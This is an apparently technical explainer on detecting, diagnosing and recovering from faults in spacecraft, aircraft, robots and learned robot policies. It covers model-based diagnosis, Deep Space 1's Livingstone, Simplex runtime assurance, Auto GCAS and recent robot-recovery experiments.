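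Since the method needs only a description of healthy behaviour, it can locate kinds of fault nobody has seen before, but it also allows some absurd diagnoses. Suppose a third lamp, D, is connected to the same supply and is lit. The sensible diagnosis is that lamps B and C are broken. The theory also returns {A, D}, in which the supply is dead and lamp D has a fault that makes it glow without electricity. Both diagnoses involve two faults, so engineers can't choose between them by counting faults. They have to add a rule about how lamps can fail. Reiter's framework allows this, but each such rule makes the method rely more on listing faults in advance.

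Computation is the other difficulty. A system of *n* parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations of faulty parts, or 32 for the five-part circuit and more than a million for 20 parts. Reiter's search therefore takes one conflict set, tries each of its members as the faulty part, and looks for a further conflict only where something remains unexplained. It finds the smallest diagnoses first, so engineers can stop it at, say, two simultaneous faults. (As first published, the procedure could miss some diagnoses, and other researchers later corrected it.)

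### Measuring and testing

When several candidates remain, another measurement may distinguish between them. In the arithmetic circuit, the output of multiplier 1 would be 4 if that multiplier is faulty and 6 if adder 1 is. The output of multiplier 2 would be 6 in both cases, so measuring it would be almost useless.

De Kleer and Williams turn this into a calculation. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the candidates' probabilities *p*ᵢ:

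*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the expected entropy afterwards and recommends the measurement with the lowest value. If every part of the circuit has a 1% chance of being faulty and only the four minimal diagnoses are considered, the entropy starts at 1.08 bits. Measuring multiplier 1 would reduce it to about 0.08 bits on average, while measuring multiplier 2 would reduce it only to about 1.0.

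This method assumes that taking a measurement does not affect the device and that a measured value stays the same afterwards, which rules out intermittent faults. Active diagnosis can separate candidates as well as expose hidden faults. The system makes a test move, an action chosen at least partly for the information it will produce. Switching the heater to a backup supply for a few minutes would distinguish the two faults with identical rows in the signature table without a voltmeter. If the temperature recovers, the original supply was at fault, and if it stays low, the element probably is. When a camera cannot show whether a robot's gripper is holding a cup, the robot can raise the gripper slightly and check the load on its wrist.

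Sheikhi and colleagues consider test inputs most valuable when noise nearly hides the effect of a fault, or when a fault closely resembles an ordinary disturbance, such as a draught.

Diagnostic tests are risky because they act on a machine whose condition is unknown. A short thruster pulse can show whether a satellite's rotation sensor responds, but if the satellite is already spinning, the pulse may make it spin faster. Reopening a valve to see whether a leak returns wastes more propellant. Tests also take time, during which the original fault may spread.

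A test can also destroy evidence. Restarting a computer may clear the memory that recorded what went wrong, and moving a loose connector may make it work again for a week. The result can also mislead if the test relies on the faulty part. If both of the heater's supplies run through the same corroded plug, the temperature stays low after switching supplies, and the diagnosis wrongly points to the heating element. It therefore makes sense to take harmless measurements first and to run a test only when its result could change the response.

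### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA tried model-based diagnosis on a spacecraft in flight. Deep Space 1 was a probe built to test new technology, and for parts of one week a program called Remote Agent controlled it. Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis engine called Livingstone. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain how the parts worked together, using the example of switching on the camera:

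1. The executive sends the command, and Livingstone receives a copy.
2. Livingstone combines its last estimate of the spacecraft's state with its model to predict the next state and the readings that should follow. The predictions are coarse. The switch sensor and the current sensor, for example, should both be consistent with the camera being on.
3. If the readings differ from the prediction, Livingstone looks for the likeliest component failures that would explain them.
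4. The executive asks for a remedy. Livingstone uses the same model to find the cheapest reachable state that meets the executive's needs, and it returns the first action, such as repeating the command or resetting a device.

The model covers the sensors as well as the devices they measure, because sensors fail too. If the switch sensor reads "off" while the camera is drawing its normal current, a single failed sensor explains both readings. If the camera is drawing no current either, the switch itself is more likely to have failed.

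*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes Remote Agent's flight test. Engineers simulated all the faults on healthy hardware, and Remote Agent could not distinguish them from real ones. The first run began on May 17. When the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running. The next morning it failed to stop the ion engine on schedule, and the team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives achieved.

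A six-hour run on May 21 covered the rest. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's statement *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Remote Agent fixed an apparently failed electronics unit by reactivating it. It then attributed another set of odd readings to a failed sensor, not to the device the sensor monitored. The third fault was a small thruster stuck closed. Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that Remote Agent switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft that did not need that thruster.

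Nayak and colleagues count 100% of the objectives as achieved, which is fair for a technology demonstration. The result is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the team chose a handful of faults in advance and had tested Livingstone on hundreds of likely failures before the flight. Livingstone diagnosed neither of the week's two real problems, which were of a different kind from those faults.

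The ion engine kept running because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. The programming error that caused this had not shown up in thousands of opportunities on the ground. People found it by late that afternoon. During the second run, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up, but its estimate of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the real one. The mismatch was harmless. Nayak and colleagues describe the situation as out of scope for the experiment, but a diagnosis engine in regular service would have to handle others like it.

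NASA continued the work with a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. The Space.com article *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports encouraging results, again with simulated faults.

### Named features inside a robot policy

Livingstone's model lists parts whose functions engineers had specified. A learned robot policy has no such list, because training, not a designer, determines what its internal numbers represent. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to recover a similar list of internal features from the trained network. Their method, MIND, then uses these features both to raise an alarm and to explain it.

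At every step, each layer of a policy produces long lists of numbers, and each number reflects many things at once. To separate them, MIND trains a sparse autoencoder, which represents each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. For OpenVLA, one of the policies tested, the autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which about 50 were active at a time.

The features have no assigned meanings at first, so Ahmed and colleagues named them using a set of concepts chosen in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired, both in the recordings used to choose the name and in a separate set.

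To test whether the policy acts through these features, the researchers forced single features to a high value while OpenVLA was running. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another policy, π0.5, forcing the feature named for movement in one direction pushed the arm in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore predict the policy's next action without accurately describing what the feature causes.

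While the robot works, the monitor records whether each named feature is on, how much of the recent past it has been on, and how often it switches. In the basic version, the failure score *s* is a weighted sum of these numbers *z*ⱼ, so its distance from the average score of successful runs splits exactly into separate terms:

*s* − *s̄* = Σ *w*ⱼ(*z*ⱼ − *z̄*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of each number and the bars mark averages over successful runs. Each term shows how far one number has drifted from normal and how strongly that drift pushes the score towards failure. MIND adds up the terms for each concept and ranks the concepts. A language model then turns the ranking and the record into a short note.

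Suppose a gripper closes just short of a bowl. A camera can't show whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports an early decision to close.

Ahmed and colleagues tested detection and diagnosis separately. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. For diagnosis, they counted how often the note named the right category of failure.

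| Policy and setting | Detection (AUROC) | Right failure category |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 33% of detected failures |
| OpenVLA, simulation, three sets of tasks | 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 | 15 of 48 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulation, two tasks | 0.58 and 0.72 | none given |
| π0.5, real robot, placing a pot and lid | 0.70 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 4 of 10 |

With π0.5 in simulation, the monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successful runs, but the notes gave the right category for only a third of the detected failures. The gap was wider on one of OpenVLA's task sets, where the monitor caught all 19 failures and the notes gave the right category for 2.

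A system can detect failures well but diagnose them poorly because the two tasks need different information. Detection only requires separating failures from successes, so a feature whose activity drops in every kind of failure is ideal for it but useless for telling one kind from another. A simple rule that read the same record did about as well as the language model, scoring 36% on π0.5 and 16 of 48 on OpenVLA, so a better language model would probably not help much. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak diagnosis to the concepts, which do not cover the phases of a task that distinguish the failure types.

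The concept ranked highest in an explanation contributed most to the alarm, but it is not necessarily the cause of the failure. The exact split into terms also does not apply to the tree-based model that scored 0.991 for π0.5 in simulation. The notes were fairly faithful to the record, with 75% of the language model's answers matching it on π0.5 and 85% to 89% on OpenVLA, but a note that describes the record correctly can still identify the wrong failure.

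Practical reasons partly explain the low detection scores. Ahmed and colleagues evaluated LingBot-VLA only on the opening frames of each run, because failed runs last longer and a detector could have identified them by their length. The pot-lifting task scored 0.58, and 58 of its 91 failures happened after the robot had grasped the pot, too late to appear in those frames.

On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA. The scores on the robot, 0.70 and 0.60, are statistically compatible with guessing. The best of several variants reached 0.84 and 0.70, though picking the best of several tends to overstate a method's performance. The short recordings are not just a flaw of the experiment, because a monitor that had to stop the robot itself would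 have equally little of the failure to work from if it were to act in time.

Diagnosis on the real robot was no better than in simulation. In the pot task, the notes often failed to distinguish a lid that the robot never grasped from one that it grasped but did not place, because features for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand was empty. The notes were right 3 times out of 8 when the record was trimmed to the best feature for each concept, but only once with the full record.

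### Causes that are not on the list

Greg Stanley and Associates use the term "novel fault" for a fault that the developers did not consider, and warn that it is hard even to imagine every possible fault. When a novel fault occurs, a diagnoser that must choose from a fixed list will still name a fault on that list, possibly with high confidence.

Suppose a heater's temperature swings up and down every few seconds, which neither a worn element nor a low voltage normally causes. If the diagnostic software includes only those two causes, it still divides 100% between them. Each cause's share is proportional to how common the cause is, multiplied by how often it would produce these readings.

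| Cause | How common | Chance of these readings | Share without "unknown" | Share with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn element | 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 16% |
| Low voltage | 1% | 0.01% | 9% | 2% |
| Unknown | 0.1% | 5% | not included | 82% |

Without the last row, "unknown", the software reports a worn element with 91% confidence, although a worn element would almost never produce such readings. The confidence is high only because the other listed cause fits even worse. Including the "unknown" row corrects this, but someone has to estimate how common unknown faults are, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. If they are ten times rarer than the table assumes, the probability of an unknown fault falls from 82% to 31%.

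In model-based diagnosis, each component can have an unknown mode. Williams (2003), in a lecture at MIT, gives every component such a mode, which places no constraints on the component's behaviour and so fits any reading. The diagnosis can then be that valve 3 is behaving in a way the model doesn't describe, which is often enough reason to stop using it. The unknown mode must have a low probability, because otherwise it would always be chosen.

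This still covers only the parts in the model. If a description of the two lamps leaves out the wiring, a broken wire to lamp B will look like a broken lamp B. De Kleer and Williams suggest treating assumptions such as "there is no short circuit" as things that can fail, just like parts. But a fault can still arise somewhere that nobody thought to model, as the executive's programming error did on Deep Space 1. A diagnoser therefore needs a "none of these" answer for the system as a whole, as well as for each part.

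A diagnoser must also be able to report that nothing is wrong. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false, and a diagnoser that assumes every alarm is real will assign a cause to each false one. On the cup-stacking task in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the notes described at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts as normal.

A useful diagnostic report distinguishes ambiguous causes from unknown ones. If the heater has either a worn element or a low voltage, a response that deals with both is safe, and the report should list both with their probabilities. If no known cause fits, there may be no prepared response to rely on. Reporting only the top candidate hides this difference. A confident wrong diagnosis can be dangerous, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco misclassified a collision in 2023 and chose its next manoeuvre based on that error.

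The reported confidence should be the probability that the diagnosis is correct, not just the probability that the robot is failing. If a monitor assigns a 95% probability to a failure, and its diagnoses of real failures are right a third of the time, the probability that the robot is failing for the stated reason is about 32%. Confidence should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of diagnoses reported at 80% confidence are correct. Checking calibration requires many faults with known causes, which are scarce. The real robot's 3 correct diagnoses out of 8, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

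## Choosing and carrying out a response

After an alarm, the system has to act, with or without a diagnosis. The possible responses differ in how much work they interrupt and how much information about the fault they require. Engineers often order them from least to most disruptive and start with the first that has a reasonable chance of working.

| Response | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
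| Retry | A robot reaches for the cup again | The cause was temporary |
| Switch to a spare | A satellite starts its backup computer | The spare does not have the same fault |
| Reconfigure the controller | A heater sends all its power through one of its two elements | The diagnosis names the right part, and the remaining parts are strong enough |
| Continue with reduced function | A rover drives more slowly on five of its six wheels | A smaller goal is still worth pursuing |
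| Enter a safe state | A spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and waits | A safe state exists and is within reach |
| Ask a person | Engineers on Earth investigate a valve | The answer can arrive in time |

Asking a person usually accompanies another response. Psyche, for example, shut off its thrusters before anyone on Earth began looking for the cause.

Reconfiguration changes how the controller uses the parts that still work. Suppose a heater has two elements that can each deliver up to 10 watts, and its controller splits the power equally. To deliver 8 watts, it sends 4 to each element. If one burns out, a small program between the controller and the heater can redirect all 8 watts to the other, and the controller carries on as before. In general, if *B* describes how commands *u* affect the healthy machine and *B*f describes how commands affect the faulty one, the program looks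 for new commands *u*f that have the same effect:

*B*f *u*f = *B* *u*

If the controller requests 14 watts, no set of commands can deliver it, because the remaining element can produce only 10. The heater must then run at a lower temperature, which is the next step on the ladder. The method also depends heavily on a correct diagnosis. If the program misidentifies the failed element, it will send all the power to the dead one, and a heater that was still delivering half its heat will go cold.

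### Recovery times in spacecraft

Spacecraft designers often avoid relying on such a precise diagnosis by replacing more than the faulty part. *AOCS/GNC Autonomy and FDIR* (Bergner, Falcoz and colleagues, 2019), a presentation on attitude control at Airbus, gives an example for satellites in Earth orbit. When a satellite points the wrong way or one of its wheels spins too fast, it needs to replace only its attitude control units, but it also switches to its spare processor and all its other spare platform units because this keeps the design simple. If the problem persists, the satellite tries further combinations in safe mode, ending with a "last chance" configuration.

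The presentation lists design figures for recovering from a critical failure, such as the loss of the main computer:

| Response | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| A second computer, already running in parallel, takes over | under 2 seconds |
| Warm restart, which reuses saved data | under 10 seconds |
| Cold restart into normal operation | under 60 seconds |
| Safe mode, then an automatic restart of the interrupted task | within 5 to 60 minutes |

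Faster recovery isn't always better. A probe must fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit around a planet, and it may fly past if it stops the burn to wait for instructions. On Mars Express and Venus Express, engineers disabled fault monitoring during the burn to prevent this, which left the probes more vulnerable to hardware failures.

For JUICE, a European mission to Jupiter, Airbus compared three ways to keep the monitoring on. A second computer could run in parallel and take over within about 2 seconds, or stand by and take over within about 5 seconds. The third option was to enter safe mode, let the spacecraft settle and resume the burn automatically after about 10 minutes. Bergner and colleagues say the third option was chosen because it was the simplest and coped best with all types of failure. The mission could tolerate the delay, although it made the burn slightly less efficient.

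Adding fault protection can be counterproductive, since each additional monitor can trigger false alarms. Most safe-mode events reportedly do not correspond to a hardware failure.

### When stopping is safe

Whether a state is safe depends on the machine and its surroundings. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a car or a helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its nearest equivalent is to circle clear of obstacles, which it can do only until its fuel runs out. A spacecraft near another one can move to an orbit that keeps them apart.

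For automated road vehicles, the safe state is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop in or beside the lane. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can reach in the circumstances, which may still be considerable.

A designer needs several fallback plans and a rule for choosing between them based on both the fault and the location. Suppose a car loses one of its cameras in a tunnel. Stopping would block a lane where other drivers may see the car late, and its passengers would have nowhere safe to go. If the car can still follow the lane with its remaining sensors, driving slowly to the exit is probably safer, but if it can't, stopping at once may be the least bad option. The fallback manoeuvre itself can also do harm, as it did when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over after its 2023 collision.

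### Switching to a trusted controller

A safe state is useful only while the system can still reach it. If a car is 40 metres from a wall and needs 41 metres to stop, a crash is already inevitable. Runtime assurance prevents the system from reaching that point. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system in normal operation, and a simple, trusted controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

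The design relies on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe. For a car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with maximum braking *a* and distance *d* left, the car is in this region if:

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. The switch repeats the following steps, here ten times a second:

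1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "keep the current speed".
2. The monitor predicts the car's state one step later if it follows the command.
3. If the trusted controller could still stop the car from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller brakes immediately.

The car covers 2 metres per step. At 45 metres from the wall, the predicted distance is 43 metres, so the car may continue. At 41 metres, the prediction is 39, which is less than the 40 metres the car needs to stop, so the trusted controller brakes. If the car starts inside the recoverable region, it stays there, because any command that would take it outside is replaced by braking that keeps it inside. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems (2020)* describes a common alternative to predicting each step. Engineers shrink the region in advance by the furthest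 the state could move in one step, and the system switches to the trusted controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

This argument makes no assumptions about the complex controller, so it requires no diagnosis. The braking is the same whether the complex controller is buggy software, a badly trained network or a distracted human driver.

Aircraft already use this idea. According to *Certified Control (2021)*, the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The F-16 fighter has the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up sharply. When that path, plus a safety margin, would touch the terrain,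 the system carries out the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious, because a distracted or disoriented pilot would have needed the same manoeuvre. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control (2023)*.

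### Choosing the moment to take over

If the trusted controller takes over too early, it interrupts normal work unnecessarily. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them unprotected. The designers therefore studied when pilots felt a recovery had become urgent. They decided that the system should start a manoeuvre less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, later than an alert pilot would act.

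Such precision requires a good estimate of the recoverable region. One equation gives this region for the car, but the exact region may be impossible to calculate for a machine with many interacting motions. Engineers can calculate a smaller region in advance, which is safe but causes needless switches. The system can also simulate the recovery manoeuvre during operation, as Auto GCAS does, but simulation takes more computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

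In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) certify many small safe regions in advance for different conditions and several backup controllers, and the robot assembles the ones relevant to its current situation as it drives. On a path-following task, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time available for each control step. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot driven by a learned controller.

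Simulating the recovery also lets a system use a backup controller that nobody has proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each proposed recovery while it is running. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In the paper's simulations, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though some of the networks' commands were unsafe.

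Another variation, the safety filter, replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. A car, for example, would brake gently at first instead of braking suddenly at full force. Hobbs and colleagues say that this avoids chatter, the rapid alternation between two controllers that can wear out machinery. But Jäger and colleagues argue that filters can chatter too, because small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly turn the safety rule on and off.

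### What a trusted controller cannot fix

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance (2017)* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fault elsewhere can invalidate the calculation behind the switch. If worn brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A monitor that still assumes a deceleration of 5 will switch about 40 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it. The design then needs detection and diagnosis, which it otherwise omits, at least to establish that the brakes are weak.

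If an F-16's navigation system reported the wrong orientation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems that supply its data and does not activate if one has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up would be dangerous.

Learned perception is even harder to monitor. The rule for the wall depends on the monitor being able to measure the distance to it. If a neural network overlooks a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the network's output will not trigger braking. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling but doubt that it transfers easily to learned components. Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned,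 so engineers would need to establish that the monitor is more trustworthy than the network it supervises. An independent sensor, such as a laser that measures distance directly, helps, but only with hazards it can detect.

Systems with several trusted responses may also have to choose between them. For example, an aircraft may be about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. One approach, which Hobbs and colleagues compare to how a human pilot reacts, is to deal with the most urgent danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses the airspace boundary. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would be more expensive to develop.

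### What a diagnosis is worth

A single emergency response works well when it suits every cause. For less urgent alarms, always stopping can be wasteful, and matching the response to the cause can work better. On Deep Space 1, Livingstone reset one device and worked around another. Bergner and colleagues expect better fault isolation to let spacecraft replace single units, with less disruption to the mission and less investigation on the ground.

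The value of a diagnosis is the expected loss from the best single action minus the expected loss from acting on the diagnosis. Suppose a delivery robot detects something in its path, and 90% of such alarms are sensor glitches while 10% are real obstructions. The loss from continuing is 0 if the alarm is a glitch and 100 if the obstruction is real, while the loss from stopping is always 5.

| Policy | Loss if glitch (90%) | Loss if obstruction (10%) | Expected loss |
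|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Always stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Act on a perfect diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

Without a diagnosis, the robot should stop at every alarm. A perfect diagnosis cuts the expected loss per alarm from 5 to 0.5, a reduction of 4.5. If obtaining the diagnosis adds more than 4.5 to the loss, for instance through sensors, computing or delay, the robot should stop without one.

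Real diagnoses are sometimes wrong. If the error rate *e* is the same for glitches and obstructions, the expected loss is:

0.9 × 5*e* + 0.1 × (5(1 − *e*) + 100*e*) = 0.5 + 14*e*

At an error rate of 10%, the loss is 1.9, still much less than the loss from always stopping. It reaches 5 at an error rate of about 32%. Beyond that, a robot that follows the diagnosis does worse than one that ignores it and always stops, even if the diagnosis is right more often than not. Most of the added loss comes from mistaking an obstruction for a glitch, which adds 95, while the opposite mistake adds only 5.

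The robot can avoid the problem by treating the diagnosis as a probability. Continuing has an expected loss of 100 times the probability of an obstruction, so the robot should continue only when that probability is below 5%. A weak diagnosis never lowers the probability that far, so the robot keeps stopping as if it had no diagnosis. This method works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

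The value of a diagnosis also depends on how common each cause is. If only 1% of alarms were real, the robot would do best without a diagnosis to continue every time, at an expected loss of 1, and a perfect diagnosis would reduce that loss by just 0.95. The value peaks at 4.75 when 5% of alarms are real, because stopping and continuing then have the same expected loss. It falls to zero when the same action is best for every cause, as with a dive towards the ground.

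### Retrying without a diagnosis

A robot can respond to every predicted failure in the same way, without diagnosing the cause. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, added a small network that uses a robot policy's internal features to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. When the estimate is high enough, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again.

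The researchers tested three policies in simulation on long, multi-step tasks. With the method, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5 and from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST. This amounts to 19% to 48% fewer failures, depending on the policy. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain, since it was only 0.7 percentage points on the random seeds not used to choose the settings.

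On shorter tasks, where the policies already did well, the gains were mostly small, and three of the nine results were slightly negative. Landeg and Tambe explain the risk with a formula. Let *S* and *F* be the shares of attempts that succeed and fail without help. If the response repairs a fraction *c* of the failures but spoils a fraction *b* of the successes, the success rate changes by:

*cF* − *bS*

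On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, so a response that spoiled 1% of those successes would lower the success rate even if it repaired every failure. One setting measurably lowered π0.5's success on the long tasks, from 94.7% to 92.8%. It combined a low alarm threshold with retreats of up to 150 steps, so frequent alarms may have used up the time the robot needed to finish.

Retracing the arm's path does not put a fallen object back, and retrying cannot help when the task has become impossible or needs a different approach.

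### Checking that the response worked

A command can run without error and still not fix the fault. For example, the software may signal a valve to open, but the valve stays shut. The system should therefore measure the function it lost, such as flow through the pipe, and escalate to the next response if that function has not returned.

A system that switches to a trusted controller also needs a rule for switching back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched system may return control to the component that caused the problem and have to take over again moments later. Auto GCAS, a latched system, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other latched systems wait for a person to reset them.

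DiMuRe, a system for robot arms that Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiMuRe*, tested in simulation, combines a diagnosis, several possible responses and a check after each attempt to recover a grasp. A fixed program performs the task while a monitor watches for problems such as a dropped object. When the robot needs a new grasp, DiMuRe considers three methods in a fixed order. It can replay the program's recorded grasp, shifted to the object's new position. It can calculate a new grasp from the object's shape, or it can call GraspVLA, a learned grasping policy. For each method, it follows the same procedure:

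1. It measures the object's position again. If the view is poor, the arm moves up and takes another look.
2. It checks whether the method is usable, for instance whether a recorded grasp exists and enough time remains.
3. It runs the method and checks whether the gripper is holding the object.
4. If the check fails, it tries the next method.

To confirm a grasp, the monitor checks that the gripper is neither fully closed nor too wide open. It then moves the arm more than 2.5 centimetres and checks that the object's movement matches the arm's to within 3.5 centimetres. If the arm moved only 3 centimetres, an object left behind would pass this test, so the monitor also needs evidence that the object is no longer resting on anything.

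DiMuRe considers at most three methods per task and reserves some time for finishing the job. An unusable method still counts towards the limit. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that, because the system considers methods in a fixed order, it may exhaust the budget before reaching one that would work.

### How well DiMuRe recovered

Yi and colleagues scheduled disturbances in 801 simulated runs of 30 task programs. The disturbances moved or tipped over objects, made them slip from the gripper, pushed the arm aside or shifted an object's target location. In the fullest version, a language model that also accepts images could write new code to finish the task after the original program ended or got stuck.

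| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, no added recovery | 470 | 58.68% | 4.65 s |
| Reuse of the program's own movements | 590 | 73.66% | 5.24 s |
| Separate recovery skills | 525 | 65.54% | 5.91 s |
| Local recovery, combining both | 622 | 77.65% | 5.47 s |
| Local recovery and replanning, with a larger step budget | 656 | 81.90% | 19.59 s |

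Different methods helped with different disturbances. When an object slipped from the gripper, reusing recorded movements raised the number of completed tasks from 38 to 72 out of 90. Reusing them made no difference when the object's orientation changed, because the recorded grasp no longer fitted, but the separate skills raised the number of completed tasks from 26 to 47 out of 81.

Local recovery succeeded in 159 of the 331 runs that the original program had failed, but failed in 7 of the 470 that it had completed. It needed fewer movement steps on average, 310 instead of 329, but took longer because sensing and checking take time even when the arm is still. Replanning was much slower, averaging 63 seconds in the 180 runs that used it. That may be acceptable for a robot clearing a table but would be too slow in an emergency. All three main versions completed all 90 undisturbed runs, so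 adding recovery did no visible harm when nothing went wrong.

The diagnoses were much less reliable than the recoveries. Yi and colleagues could independently establish the first fault in 161 of the 801 runs. DiMuRe responded to 126 of these faults but correctly named both the type of fault and the role of the object in only 57 of the 161 (35%). It did not correctly diagnose any of the 57 changes in the target object's position or orientation. It still responded to 34 of them, and the robot then completed 28 of the tasks with local recovery alone. A new measurement of the object's position can correct the grasp even if the software misidentifies the fault.

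Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the situation again, checking which methods are usable and verifying each attempt. The robot completed 54 of 57 tasks when the diagnosis was correct, compared with 94 of 126 after any response under local recovery. Correct diagnosis may not have caused the higher success rate, because faults that were easy to diagnose may also have been easy to fix.

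The gain from replanning is hard to interpret because the replanning version could use 1,400 steps instead of 1,000 and could abandon the original program early. The simulator applied about 630 of the 801 disturbances, and the researchers confirmed a physical effect in only 105. The records don't show whether the rest had one.

The main results also exclude 90 runs in which the destination moved by only 6 centimetres. The original program completed 79 of these, local recovery 67 and the full version 69. Because the original program failed in only 11 of these runs, local recovery had few failures to repair and many successes it could disrupt. With a 12-centimetre shift, local recovery raised the number of completed runs from 49 to 77. Including the omitted runs reduces local recovery's overall gain from 19.0 to 15.7 percentage points.

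## How fast and how reliable the whole loop must be

A fault management loop protects a system only if every stage works and the last one takes effect before the damage is done. Engineers can combine both conditions into a single probability that the loop preserves its goal, such as saving a crew or returning scientific data.

### Multiplying the stages

Johnson and colleagues calculate this number as a chain of conditional probabilities, each the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier stages did. The figures below are invented.

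| Stage | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Could the monitor detect this failure, even in principle? | 0.95 |
| Detection | If so, does it raise an alarm? | 0.98 |
| Diagnosis | After the alarm, does the loop find the right cause? | 0.90 |
| Decision | Given the right cause, does it choose the right response? | 0.97 |
| Response | Does that response work in time? | 0.95 |

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

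Although every stage works at least 90% of the time, the whole loop fails almost one time in four. Perfect diagnosis would raise the loop's success rate to 0.86, while perfect detection would raise it only to 0.79. Improving any stage by one percentage point adds about the same amount, so diagnosis offers the largest gain here mainly because it has the most room to improve.

Designers can also make a stage unnecessary. Johnson and colleagues analyze a hypothetical planetary probe that responds to a loss of attitude control by trying each spare in turn, so they count diagnosis as 100% effective during the cruise to the planet. But if the probe has time to replace only one of three equally suspect components, its chance of choosing correctly is 33%.

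The same loop can work well in one phase of a mission and be useless in another. The probe has a watchdog timer, a device that restarts the computer when the software stops checking in. Johnson and colleagues assume these values:

| Stage | Cruise | Entering orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99% | 99% |
| Detection | 99.9% | 95% |
| Diagnosis and decision | 100% | 100% |
| Response | 95% | 0% |
| Whole loop | 94% | 0% |

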